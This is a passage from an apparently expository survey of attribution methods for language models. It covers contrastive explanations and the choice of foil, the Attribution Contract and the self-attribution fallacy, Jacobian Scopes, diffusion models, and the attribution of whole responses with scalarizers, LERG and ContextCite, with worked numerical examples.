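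$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

The contrastive version does this for the target and the foil and subtracts.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated most of the BLiMP test and added longer sentences. They left out two sets on subject-verb agreement because many of their sentences begin with words like "many" or "most", which could determine the verb form just as well as the noun could. The table gives MRR values for contrastive explanations of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

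| Choice to explain | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form, with the subject furthest away | 16.4 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Recipient named earlier in the sentence | 14.9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Verb form, with another noun in between | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Living or lifeless noun after a passive verb | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
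| Word such as "also" instead of "ever" | 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Singular or plural noun after "this" or "those" | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

ALTI-Logit clearly does best when the evidence is far away. Gradient norm beats it on passive verbs and on "ever", so the paper's claim of consistently better alignment is true of the averages but not of every kind of sentence. The weak results for gradient times input in the first two rows matter more in practice, because that method is popular and takes little compute. It missed distant evidence even when a foil was named.

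ALTI-Logit does not divide the direct contribution of the feed-forward blocks to the logit among the input words. These blocks come between a transformer's attention steps and transform the numbers at each position. Ferrando and colleagues studied them separately and found a single component in GPT-2 Small that favoured singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", for instance "movie" over "movies" after "William described this".

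They also found that the scores were related to whether GPT-2 XL got a sentence right, so the result goes beyond plausibility. The evidence words tended to add less to the logit difference in the sentences it got wrong, although this does not show that the low contribution caused the errors. They advise using the method for debugging, alongside other methods, rather than as a definitive explanation.

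### Pronouns in Turkish translations

The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a system translating it into English has to choose a pronoun. Sarti and colleagues used this to look for gender bias with their Inseq library. They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and had a Turkish-to-English model translate the sentences. The model chose "she" for 5 of the 49 and never produced a gender-neutral version.

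They then tested whether attribution scores follow real employment patterns, using Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. For explanations without a foil, they compared the occupation word's score with how far the occupation departs from an equal split of men and women in US labour statistics. τ was 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.22 for gradient times input, both statistically significant, and 0.09 for Integrated Gradients, which was not significant. The model seems to have relied somewhat more on the occupation when the occupation was strongly associated with one gender, but the relationship is weak and was significant for only two of the three methods.

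For the contrastive comparison, Sarti and colleagues computed results for both "she" and "he" and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each job. The difference in pronoun probability had a τ of −0.44, by far the strongest correlation in the study. They take this as support for contrastive approaches, but the figure comes from the probabilities and can be calculated without attribution. The corresponding figures for the occupation word were 0.00, −0.01 and 0.17, none of them significant.

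The contrast showed that the model's choice of pronoun follows gender stereotypes, but it did not trace that choice to the occupation word, the only part of the sentence that varied. This may be because the library compared the maps only after the scores had been reduced to unsigned vector lengths. Subtracting lengths can cancel a real effect, as the two-number example above showed.

### When a foil changes little

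In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested how much contrastive explanations differ from ordinary ones, for both people and models. The main task was to identify a person's occupation from a short biography, choosing from five medical professions. For 100 biographies, annotators marked the words that explained the answer. Some explained, for example, why the text describes a nurse, while others explained why it describes a nurse rather than a physician.

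Annotators marked 4 words on average when the question included a foil, compared with 8 when it didn't. In a surgeon's biography, for example, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too. Yet annotators answering different questions agreed with each other about as much as annotators answering the same one, which suggests that the foil did not lead them to different evidence. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

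They also compared contrastive and ordinary maps for three types of model, each in three sizes. The table shows the range of rank correlations, where 1 means both maps rank the words in the same order.

| Model | How it gives its answer | Medical biographies | Animal descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | picks from the list of labels | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | picks from the list of labels | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
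| T5 | writes the label as text | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

On film reviews, where the only labels were "positive" and "negative", the correlation was above 0.99. This fits the earlier point that with two labels, "why positive?" means the same as "why not negative?" Eberle and colleagues explained logits, for which this equivalence is not strictly guaranteed, but the result was nearly the same.

For RoBERTa, then, naming a foil made little difference. It also did not bring the maps closer to the annotators' choices. With all professions combined, agreement with the annotators changed by at most 0.06 between the contrastive and ordinary versions.

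Whether this carries over to generated text depends on how one reads the T5 row. T5 chooses its label from its whole vocabulary, as any text generator does, so an ordinary map includes evidence for writing a medical profession rather than some other kind of word. Subtracting a second profession removes that evidence. The low correlations fit this account, and Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for generative models. But T5 also differs from the other two models in its architecture and training, and its answers were labels, not free text. A low correlation also shows only that the two maps differ, not that the contrastive one is better.

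Their findings cast doubt on the broader claim that contrast improves explanations simply because people think in contrasts. A stronger argument for using contrast on generated text is that an ordinary attribution map mixes together comparisons between the chosen word and its many alternatives.

### Choosing the foil

In most of these experiments, the dataset supplied the foil. A user of the method has to choose one, and that choice largely determines the explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a dentist's biography. Asking why the model chose "dentist" rather than "accountant" can identify different parts of the text as important than asking why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

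If the user expected a particular word, that word is the best foil. A known correct answer also works. When there is neither, software can use the second most probable token, which is easy to automate but often a poor foil. For example, one of Yin and Neubig's clusters for the target "black" contains "Black" and "BLACK", which GPT-2 treats as separate tokens. If one of these is the second most probable token, the attribution map will explain the capitalization rather than the choice of word.

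Synonyms cause a similar problem when the runner-up is the foil. Suppose a model describing a living room gives "sofa" a probability of 0.40, "couch" 0.35 and "chair" 0.10. The map then explains why the model ranked "sofa" above "couch", which may depend on whether earlier sentences were in British or American English. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model didn't write "chair". The BLiMP pairs don't test for this problem because one word in each pair is always ungrammatical.

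A foil can also be a group of words. The derivation above works for any set $F$ of foils:

$$\nabla \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x)}{p(F \mid x)} = \sum_{f \in F} \frac{p(f \mid x)}{p(F \mid x)}\, \nabla (z_t - z_f)$$

Here $p(F \mid x)$ is the combined probability of the group. A user could compare "he" with all feminine pronouns as a group, or group "sofa" with "couch" and compare the pair with "chair". If $F$ contains every token except the target, the result is the ordinary log-probability gradient divided by $1 - p(y_t \mid x)$, so it ranks the input words as the ordinary map does. A larger group therefore brings back some of the mixing that a single foil removes, and it helps only if the same evidence is relevant to all its members. Yin and Neubig's clusters are one way to find such groups.

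Foils longer than one token are harder to compare. If the model wrote "New York" and the reader expected "New Jersey", the two share their first word, so the comparison can start at "York" against "Jersey". If the reader expected "Los Angeles", the comparison is between "New" and "Los". But "New" also begins "New Jersey" and "New Zealand", so the map shows why the model began with "New", not why it wrote "New York".

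Comparing the remaining tokens doesn't solve this. "York" follows "New" and "Angeles" follows "Los", so the softmax sums over the vocabulary differ and no longer cancel. The log-odds of the two names therefore depends on these sums as well as on the logits. A proper comparison needs the probabilities of whole continuations, which are covered with the methods for explaining complete responses.

### Contrast applied to errors on benchmarks

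Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested the approach on newer models and longer inputs. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and tasks for software agents. Inputs for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they asked why the model had preferred a wrong token to a right one.

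Four language models each proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that corrected the answer when substituted. Tan and colleagues also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Only 41% of the mathematics failures met these requirements, as did 17% to 21% of the failures on each of the other three benchmarks. In total, about 196 of the 926 cases were usable.

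The scores come from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit difference at the output and distributes it backwards through the layers to the input. In one case, the instructions prohibited commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote one where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted heavily against the comma, but it did so only in the map for a version with 4 billion parameters, not in the small model's map.

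On three of the benchmarks, the input map alone pointed to a cause in most of the usable cases, and the most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. In one case, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. An input map reveals little about this error because the error lies in the calculation.

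Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the prompts where the smallest one had failed to follow instructions. Where the larger models corrected the error, attribution across the prompt as a whole shifted towards the right token. Where they didn't, the attribution maps looked nearly the same at every size. Tan and colleagues regard this as evidence that the larger models improve for the right reasons. However, part of the shift probably follows from the method, because it divides up the logit difference, which had changed sign in the corrected cases.

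These results are the best available evidence that contrastive maps can help with realistic errors. However, the researchers read the maps to decide whether they explained each failure, and already knew which words should have mattered, so they were again largely judging plausibility. In a separate check on the model itself, masking the highest-scored tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop it from producing the wrong token.

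The strict choice of foil also limited the sample to failures that a single different token would have fixed. This excluded errors that build up over several steps. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors will require contrasts between phrases or whole steps of reasoning.

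## Separating the influence of the prompt from that of the model's own earlier words

Choosing a foil doesn't determine whether the attribution should cover the prompt, the model's own earlier words, or both. In the French example above, the contrastive map for the formal "votre" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", which the model had just written. This correctly explains why "votre" came next, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what in the English request made the translation formal, because "Vous" is part of the formal output they want explained.

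Every generated token is an output when the model selects it and an input to every later prediction. The question "what explains this output?" therefore has at least three meanings for generated text, but only one for a film-review classifier, which never reads its own label. Which of the words available at this step made the token likely? Which words of the prompt did so, given what the model had already written? Which words of the prompt account for the response as a whole?

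### Five choices behind a map

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until someone states the question it answers. The Attribution Contract is a format for stating it, and its five parts spell SCOPE:

- the score, meaning the number the method explains, such as a logit or a log-probability
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays at its real value while the method varies the rest
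- the output to explain, which may be one token, a phrase or a full response
- the process by which the model generates, for example from left to right
- the eligible inputs, meaning the parts of the text that can receive a score

In Integrated Gradients, conditioning on a token means keeping it at its real value along the whole path instead of starting it from the baseline. The model still receives the token as input, but the token's score is exactly zero.

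The contract doesn't specify which question to ask, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Nguyen does not claim that the published list of settings is complete.

### One translation, three maps

Nguyen's main example is the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, which a model answers with "Le chien est noir." The same model, text and method give a different map in each of three settings.

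| Setting | Number explained | Stays fixed | Words that can get a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt only | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Whole span | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | the French sentence | the prompt |

In the next-token setting, most of the attribution falls on "Le chien est" because those words greatly narrow what can follow. In the prompt-only setting, it concentrates on "black", the word a translator would point to.

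The whole-span setting explains all four French words together. The log-probability of the sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and Integrated Gradients of a sum is the sum of the Integrated Gradients of each term, so the map is four prompt-only maps added together. "Dog" can get credit for "chien" and "black" for "noir", but the total no longer shows which English word contributed to which French one.

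It would be natural to assume that the prompt-only map is just the next-token map with the French words blanked out. A small invented example shows why it isn't. Let each variable be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score of "noir" be

$$F = 2 \cdot \text{black} \cdot \text{prefix} + 1.5 \cdot \text{French}$$

Here "black" helps only in combination with the prefix, because a colour fits only once the sentence has reached "est", while "French" helps by itself. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients splits the joint term equally, so "black" and the prefix each get 1, and "French" gets 1.5 from its own term. Holding the prefix fixed can change the ranking of the prompt words, because if it stays at 1, "black" gets the full 2 and overtakes "French".

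The prompt-only scores add up to the difference the prompt makes once the prefix is in place:

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x, y_{<t}) - F(x', y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ its baseline and $y_{<t}$ the generated prefix. If the prefix already determines the next word, this difference is close to zero. Software that rescales the scores to sum to one will still highlight some words strongly, so it helps to check the total before interpreting the highlighting. The sum leaves out the prompt's indirect influence through the prefix, which matters most when a model reasons in several steps.

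### The invented fact in a summary

The developer described earlier had a map that gave the summary's own earlier words most of the influence on an invented fact. If the developer concluded from this that the source document played no part, they would commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of reading a next-token map as if it explained the role of the prompt. The map divided influence between the document and the summary's earlier words, so a low share for the document does not show that it had no effect.

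Attribution to the model's own words can be useful. In the Dutch mistranslation, the informative word was *leraar*, which the model had written two steps before the wrong pronoun. A prompt-only map would not have included a score for *leraar*.

The two settings support different repairs. When the prefix dominates a next-token map, the developer has a reason to look at how the model generates, and might correct an earlier wrong word or change the decoding so that the document counts for more. When the prefix is fixed and only the document can receive attribution, the map can identify a passage to fix, such as an ambiguous sentence that the model misread.

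Before choosing, the developer can check whether the document mattered for the word. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, did this for news summaries written by the model BART. They kept the prefix, removed the article, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the full system. They also ran a version of BART without summarization training on the prefix alone. On one dataset, both article-free versions nearly matched the full system for 17.6% of tokens, and neither did for 69.6%. For example, the article wasn't needed to predict "Khan" after "Sadiq", but it was needed to predict "Cameron" after "David".

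For another 2.1% of tokens, only the summarizer run without the article matched the full system, which Xu and Durrett attribute to memorized training summaries. Errors of this kind need a third fix, a change to the training data, which cannot be identified from a map of the input. The test is also limited because a match shows only that the model could have produced the word without the article. The full system may still have used the article.

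A diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that the matching repair will work. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that unsupported claims cluster near the end of long summaries. In most of the models they tested, attention also shifted towards the generated text as the output grew. A context-aware decoding method seemed suited to correcting this shift, but it left support for the last fifth of the summary at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while raising the average for the earlier parts from 0.74 to 0.80. Splitting the document into chunks, summarizing each and merging the results raised support for the last fifth to 0.75.

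### When a large prefix share is a warning

The prefix's share of the influence can still indicate errors. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the influence on each translated token between the source sentence and the prefix. The source's share fell as the translation went on. The source's share also fell sharply when they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence, even if that start was a single token. They interpret this as the model switching to fluent text that ignores the source.

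However, longer output may account for part of any such decline. *AggTruth* (2025) points out that a passage's share of attention falls as the output grows, because the model spreads its attention over more tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 300-token document would get 97% of it after 10 generated tokens and 60% after 200, with no change in how the model treats the document. Readers therefore need to know the length of each part of the text to interpret its share.

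The balance between the prompt's influence and that of the earlier output also depends on the kind of word. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) shows heat maps in which linking words such as "the" and "which" depend mainly on the words just before them, while words with more content also depend on distant text. Hallucinated content words showed the same pattern as linking words. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a detector, *TPA*, on a similar idea. It divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the user's question, the retrieved documents and the earlier output, and groups the results by part of speech. A small contribution from the documents suggested hallucination for nouns but was normal for words like "of".

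So a prefix-heavy map of an invented date is a reasonable warning sign. But these are patterns across many words, and the developer can't use them to determine whether a particular sentence in the document led to a particular error.

### How much credit the model's own words get

Nguyen measured the split on the openly available model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, with zeros as the baseline, to explain the logit of each token in the next-token setting. The shares below ignore the sign of the scores.

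| Part of the input | Average share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens are markers that chat software places around the messages, and the system prompt is a set of standing instructions. It would be misleading to read this map as explaining the output by the prompt, because the model's own earlier words got slightly more credit than the question. But those words did not dominate. The question and the system prompt together got 35%, so the average map was less lopsided than the one in the summary example.

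The 36% should be interpreted with care because much of it fell on the marker that opens the text. Nguyen explains this as an attention sink, since models tend to attend to the first token whatever it is. The method may also have increased the marker's share. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined Integrated Gradients on a Llama 3.2 model, again starting from zeros. Near the start of the path, where the input is almost blank and unlike anything the model saw in training, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, and they dominated the total. If OLMoE behaves the same way, some of the 36% comes from the baseline.

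Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ran the attribution again. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the five highest-ranked tokens overlapped by 56% on average. The "black" and "French" example showed the same reordering on a small scale. Because the order changes, a reader can't recover the prompt-only map by ignoring the prefix in a next-token map.

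### The same token with a different score

Nguyen found a similar effect when changing only the quantity being explained, which was the logit, the log-probability or the probability of the same token.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

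The first two rows fit the earlier derivation, in which the log-probability brings in comparisons with every other token and the logit doesn't. The last row is more surprising, because the probability rises whenever the log-probability does. Their gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$$

At a single point, $p$ is one positive number, so a method that takes one gradient at the real input would rank the words identically for both. Integrated Gradients averages over a path, and $p$ changes along it. Suppose two words contribute 4 and 1 to the gradient of the log-probability early on the path, where $p$ is 0.05, and 1 and 2 later, where $p$ is 0.4. For the log-probability, the averages are 2.5 and 1.5, so the first word wins. For the probability, they are

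$$\frac{0.05 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1}{2} = 0.30 \qquad \frac{0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2}{2} \approx 0.43$$

and the second word wins. Explaining the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where the model is already fairly sure of the token.

All these correlations come from one attribution method on one main model, which limits how far they generalize. The answers were also short. A token in a 16-token answer has 7.5 generated tokens before it on average, whereas a token late in a long summary has hundreds, so the 29% is weak evidence about summaries. The experiment measured scores and did not test readers, so it shows that the fallacy would mislead people who commit it, but not how many people do. Nguyen's model also routes each token through a few of its many expert sub-networks, which causes a separate problem for Integrated Gradients that belongs with the tests of faithfulness.

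### Explaining a word, a distribution or the model's confidence

A foil is itself a change of score, from one logit to the difference between two. *Jacobian Scopes* extends the choice to quantities that don't depend on any particular word. Let $h$ be the final list of numbers from which a transformer computes its logits. The Jacobian $J_i$ records how each number in $h$ responds to small changes in the embedding of token $i$. The token's influence is

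$$\text{Influence}_i = \lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2$$

where $v$ is a direction in the space of $h$ that represents the property to explain. The formula gives the largest shift along $v$ that a nudge of fixed size to token $i$ could cause. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens, though without a sign.

Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the weights that produce the target's logit, so it is a version of gradient norm. In one example, Llama 3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and "conservative" depended on "the South".
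- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $h$ alters the whole set of next-token probabilities the most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$ itself. The length of $h$ controls how sharply the probabilities peak, and so how confident the model is.

Subtracting the foil's weights from the target's would give a contrastive version of the first.

Fisher Scope suits cases where many continuations would be acceptable. When Llama 3.2 translated Dante, "world" depended mainly on the Italian "mondo". At a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model's prediction was split between several openings, and the influence spread over several Italian words. Explaining only the opening it generated would have hidden this. Temperature Scope was more useful for number sequences. In series with recurring patterns, the model's confidence depended on earlier stretches that resembled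 the latest values.

None of the three removes the ambiguity about the prompt. Nguyen classifies them all as next-token settings that differ only in the score, so the prefix can still receive attribution, and readers can misread a Fisher map of a summary in the same way as an ordinary map.

In deletion tests, Liu and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. They used two datasets and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The best Scope beat the better of two older methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, by a statistically significant margin in 10 of 12 comparisons. Some margins were small. On one dataset with the smallest Llama model, the average fall was 1.32 for the best Scopes and 1.28 for gradient times input, against 0.26 for random tokens. Comparing the best of three Scopes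 with the best of two older methods also slightly favors the Scopes. Integrated Gradients won clearly on translation with the largest Gemma model.

In all 12 comparisons, the best Scope was Fisher or Temperature, even though neither uses the correct word. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that shift the whole distribution also affect its likely predictions most. This is plausible, and useful when the correct word is unknown. But the test measured only the correct word's probability, which is the score Semantic Scope explains. Nguyen's rule is that a test should measure the same score that the map explains. By that rule, the results don't yet show that Fisher Scope correctly explains the whole distribution or that Temperature Scope correctly explains confidence.

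### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models begin with a blank or noisy sequence and refine it over many rounds, in no fixed order. They have no prefix in the usual sense, so they raise different attribution questions. Nguyen's example is the prompt "The capital of France is", which a model completes with "Paris" after several partly filled drafts. One can ask what explains an intermediate draft, which round committed the model to Paris rather than another capital, or which prompt words explain the final answer. For the second question, the candidate explanations are rounds instead of words, so deleting words from the prompt can't test them.

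Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, describe their method as the first concrete attribution method for diffusion language models. At each round, it scores the prompt tokens while holding the tokens already filled in fixed, much like the prompt-only setting repeated over time. They tested it on a small model (355 million parameters) that filled in the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. The model drew on the text on both sides of the gap, but more on the text to the left. Its reliance on this context was unrelated to how well the result matched the original sentence in the first rounds, but the link grew stronger in later rounds, a change that a single map of the finished sentence would miss. The generated sentences were poor matches overall, with a word-overlap score of about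 12 out of 100, and Aswal and Hudelot treat their attribution scores as hypotheses that still need testing by intervention.

Diffusion models may have one advantage for this kind of analysis. Many of them learn to fill in positions that hold a special mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from Guide Labs, where Nguyen also works, argues that the mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", which makes it a natural baseline for Integrated Gradients. The OLMoE experiment used zeros as its baseline, but a left-to-right model never learns to treat a row of zeros as missing information.

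## Explaining a whole response

Every attribution method explains a number, so a function must first convert the response text into a number before the method can score the prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) calls this function a scalarizer. The choice of scalarizer largely determines whether the explanation concerns the response's exact wording or its meaning.

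### Exact wording or similar meaning

One kind of scalarizer measures how probable the original response remains when the prompt changes. It adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, as in Nguyen's whole-span setting. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens. Dividing puts long and short responses on a similar scale without changing the ranking of the prompt's parts for any one response.

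The other kind has the model write a new response to the changed prompt, and a second program measures how similar it is to the original. The program may compare embeddings of the two texts, as BERTScore does, or use a classifier that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts the other. This approach works when a company sells access to a model but reveals only the model's output text. It is slower, since a model can score a finished response in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

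Log-probability and similarity can disagree about a source's importance when removing it only changes the wording of the response. Suppose an article says that the council closed a bridge on Monday, and also quotes a spokesman who calls it "shut until further notice". The model's summary is "The bridge has been shut since Monday." Without the quotation, the model writes "closed" instead of "shut", and the probability of the original summary falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The log-probability falls by 2.3, which gives the quotation a high score. But the new summary means the same as the old one, so a similarity measure might fall only from 1 to 0.97, which gives the quotation a score near zero.

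They can also disagree when the log-probability barely changes. Suppose the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.51 and "Tuesday" 0.49, and removing a sentence changes these to 0.48 and 0.52. The log-probability of "Monday" falls by only 0.06. But if the decoding rule always takes the most probable token, the new summary contains "Tuesday" instead, and a scalarizer that detects contradictions scores this as a complete reversal. A reader tracing the source of a fact would want to see the removed sentence, while the quotation matters only to someone interested in word choice.

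In tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that log-probability ranked the parts of the input differently from the similarity measures. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings performed well under all three scalarizers they used to measure the effect of deletion. BERTScore was the closest substitute that needs only text, and participants in their user study rated it above log-probability.

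### Adding scores from different words

One way to explain a response is to run an ordinary attribution method on each of its words and add up the results, but whether the total means anything depends on the units used to measure each effect. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* that a change in the prompt can seem to affect one output word more than the others only because that word had a high probability to begin with.

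Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the probability of one output word from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of another from 0.1 to 0.01. The first drop is larger (0.30 against 0.09), but the first word is still two-thirds as likely as before, while the second is only a tenth as likely. The sum of the drops, 0.39, is also meaningless, because the probability of both words together was only 0.09 at the start. The drops in log-probability are 0.41 and 2.30, and their sum, 2.71, is the drop in the log-probability of the pair, whose probability falls from 0.09 to 0.006.

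Scores for logits can't be added across output words to explain a whole response, since a prompt word can raise all the logits by the same amount without changing any probability. Some software rescales scores to sum to one for each output word. Adding these scores is also unsafe, because an output word that hardly depends on the prompt then counts as much as one that depends on it entirely.

Log-probabilities avoid these errors. They also suit any method, such as Shapley values, whose scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of its scores for each output. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in a popular Shapley value library, produces separate scores for each output token, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues could add these to explain a full response.

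But a correct total can still mislead. A fall of 2.3 in an output word's log-probability counts the same whether the word is "not" or "the". A sentence that raises one output word's log-probability by 2 and lowers another's by 2 scores zero, although it affected both.

### Pairs of words in a conversation

Tuan and colleagues avoid the total by scoring every pair of input and output words. Their method, LERG, explains replies in conversation, where the links between words are often indirect. For example, no word in the reply "Good. Thank you for asking." translates a word in the question "How are you today?"

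LERG changes only the input message and measures the effect on each word of the reply. One version resembles Shapley values. For each input word $x_i$, it draws $m$ random subsets $\tilde{x}$ of the other words, adds $x_i$ to each, and averages the change in the log-probability of the output word $y_j$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\tilde{x}} \big[ \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<j}) \big]$$

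The scores should add up to roughly $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, the change the message makes to the reply's log probability. A second version, which resembles LIME, fits a linear formula to each output word's new probability divided by its original one.

These formulas use a human-written reply from the dataset. Tuan and colleagues chose this because a generated reply is only one random sample and may contain accumulated errors. The scores therefore show which words of the message make the human reply likely, and they don't explain anything the model wrote.

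The researchers tested LERG on two small GPT-style models trained on everyday conversations. Removing the words LERG scored highest hurt the models' predictions more than removing those chosen by the corresponding older methods, by 12.8% for the Shapley-like version and 2.2% for the LIME-like one. In a separate test, judges saw only the highest-scored fifth of a message's words and had to pick the right reply from four. They succeeded 56% of the time with LERG's Shapley-like version, 54% with ordinary sampled Shapley values and 36% with randomly chosen words. So most of the benefit came from the Shapley approach, and switching to logarithms added a little.

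### Removing sentences at random

A score for every pair of words is manageable for a one-line message but not for a long document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead score whole sentences of the context, meaning the documents supplied with a question, for their effect on the response. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the context, each with a random half or so of the sentences removed, and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response for each copy. The list $v$ records which sentences are present (1) and absent (0).
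2. Convert each probability into log-odds, $\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, whereas log-odds have no limits.
3. Fit a linear formula, $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, to the log-odds. Each sentence's weight $w_i$ is its attribution score.

This is close to LIME with sentences in place of words. Like some earlier surrogate methods, ContextCite also keeps the formula sparse, meaning that most weights are zero. It fits the weights with LASSO, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$. The penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 removals. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but LASSO can estimate them well if only a few matter. Cohen-Wang and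 colleagues found that usually only a few do. In the Antarctic example, two sentences accounted for most of the response.

For a long response, the second step makes little difference. The probability of the whole text is tiny, so $1 - f(v)$ is almost 1 and the log-odds nearly equal the summed log-probability. The scores therefore have the same weaknesses as that sum, including that it doesn't show which words changed.

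A small invented case shows the calculation. A user asks when a museum closed, and the model answers "March 2021." The context has three sentences:

1. "The museum closed for repairs in March 2021."
2. "Visitors have been unable to enter since March 2021."
3. "It owns 4,000 paintings."

With three sentences there are only eight combinations, so the example uses them all instead of drawing at random.

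| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 1, 2 | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| 1, 3 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2, 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −3.18 |
| none | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Because every combination appears once, the ordinary regression weight of a sentence is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For sentence 1, that is 2.58 − (−0.91) = 3.49. Sentence 2 gets 2.64 and sentence 3 gets −0.24. A LASSO penalty that shrinks each weight toward zero by 0.4 leaves 3.09, 2.24 and 0, so sentence 3, the one about paintings, drops out. With a weight of 3.09, including sentence 1 multiplies the estimated odds of the answer by $e^{3.09}$, or about 22.

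Removing one sentence at a time would understate the importance of sentences 1 and 2 here. Starting from the full context, the log-probability falls by only 0.24 without sentence 1 and 0.08 without sentence 2, because each makes up for the loss of the other. When both are removed, it falls by 3.17. Random removals include cases where both are missing, so both sentences get credit.

The linear formula still can't represent a case where either of two sentences is enough for the answer. When both are removed, it predicts a probability of about 14%, but the true figure is 4% or 5%. It would also be inaccurate when an answer needs two sentences together, such as an answer giving the dates a museum closed and reopened.

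Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how often this matters by comparing the predicted and actual effects of random removals, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on question answering and news summaries. ContextCite's predictions ranked the effects well, though this measure somewhat favours it because it uses the same kind of removal as the fitting. On the deletion test, ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, even when fitted on only 32 removals. Attention weights came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In all these tests, the methods explained single sentences from the responses, so the results don't show how well one set of scores covers a long answer.

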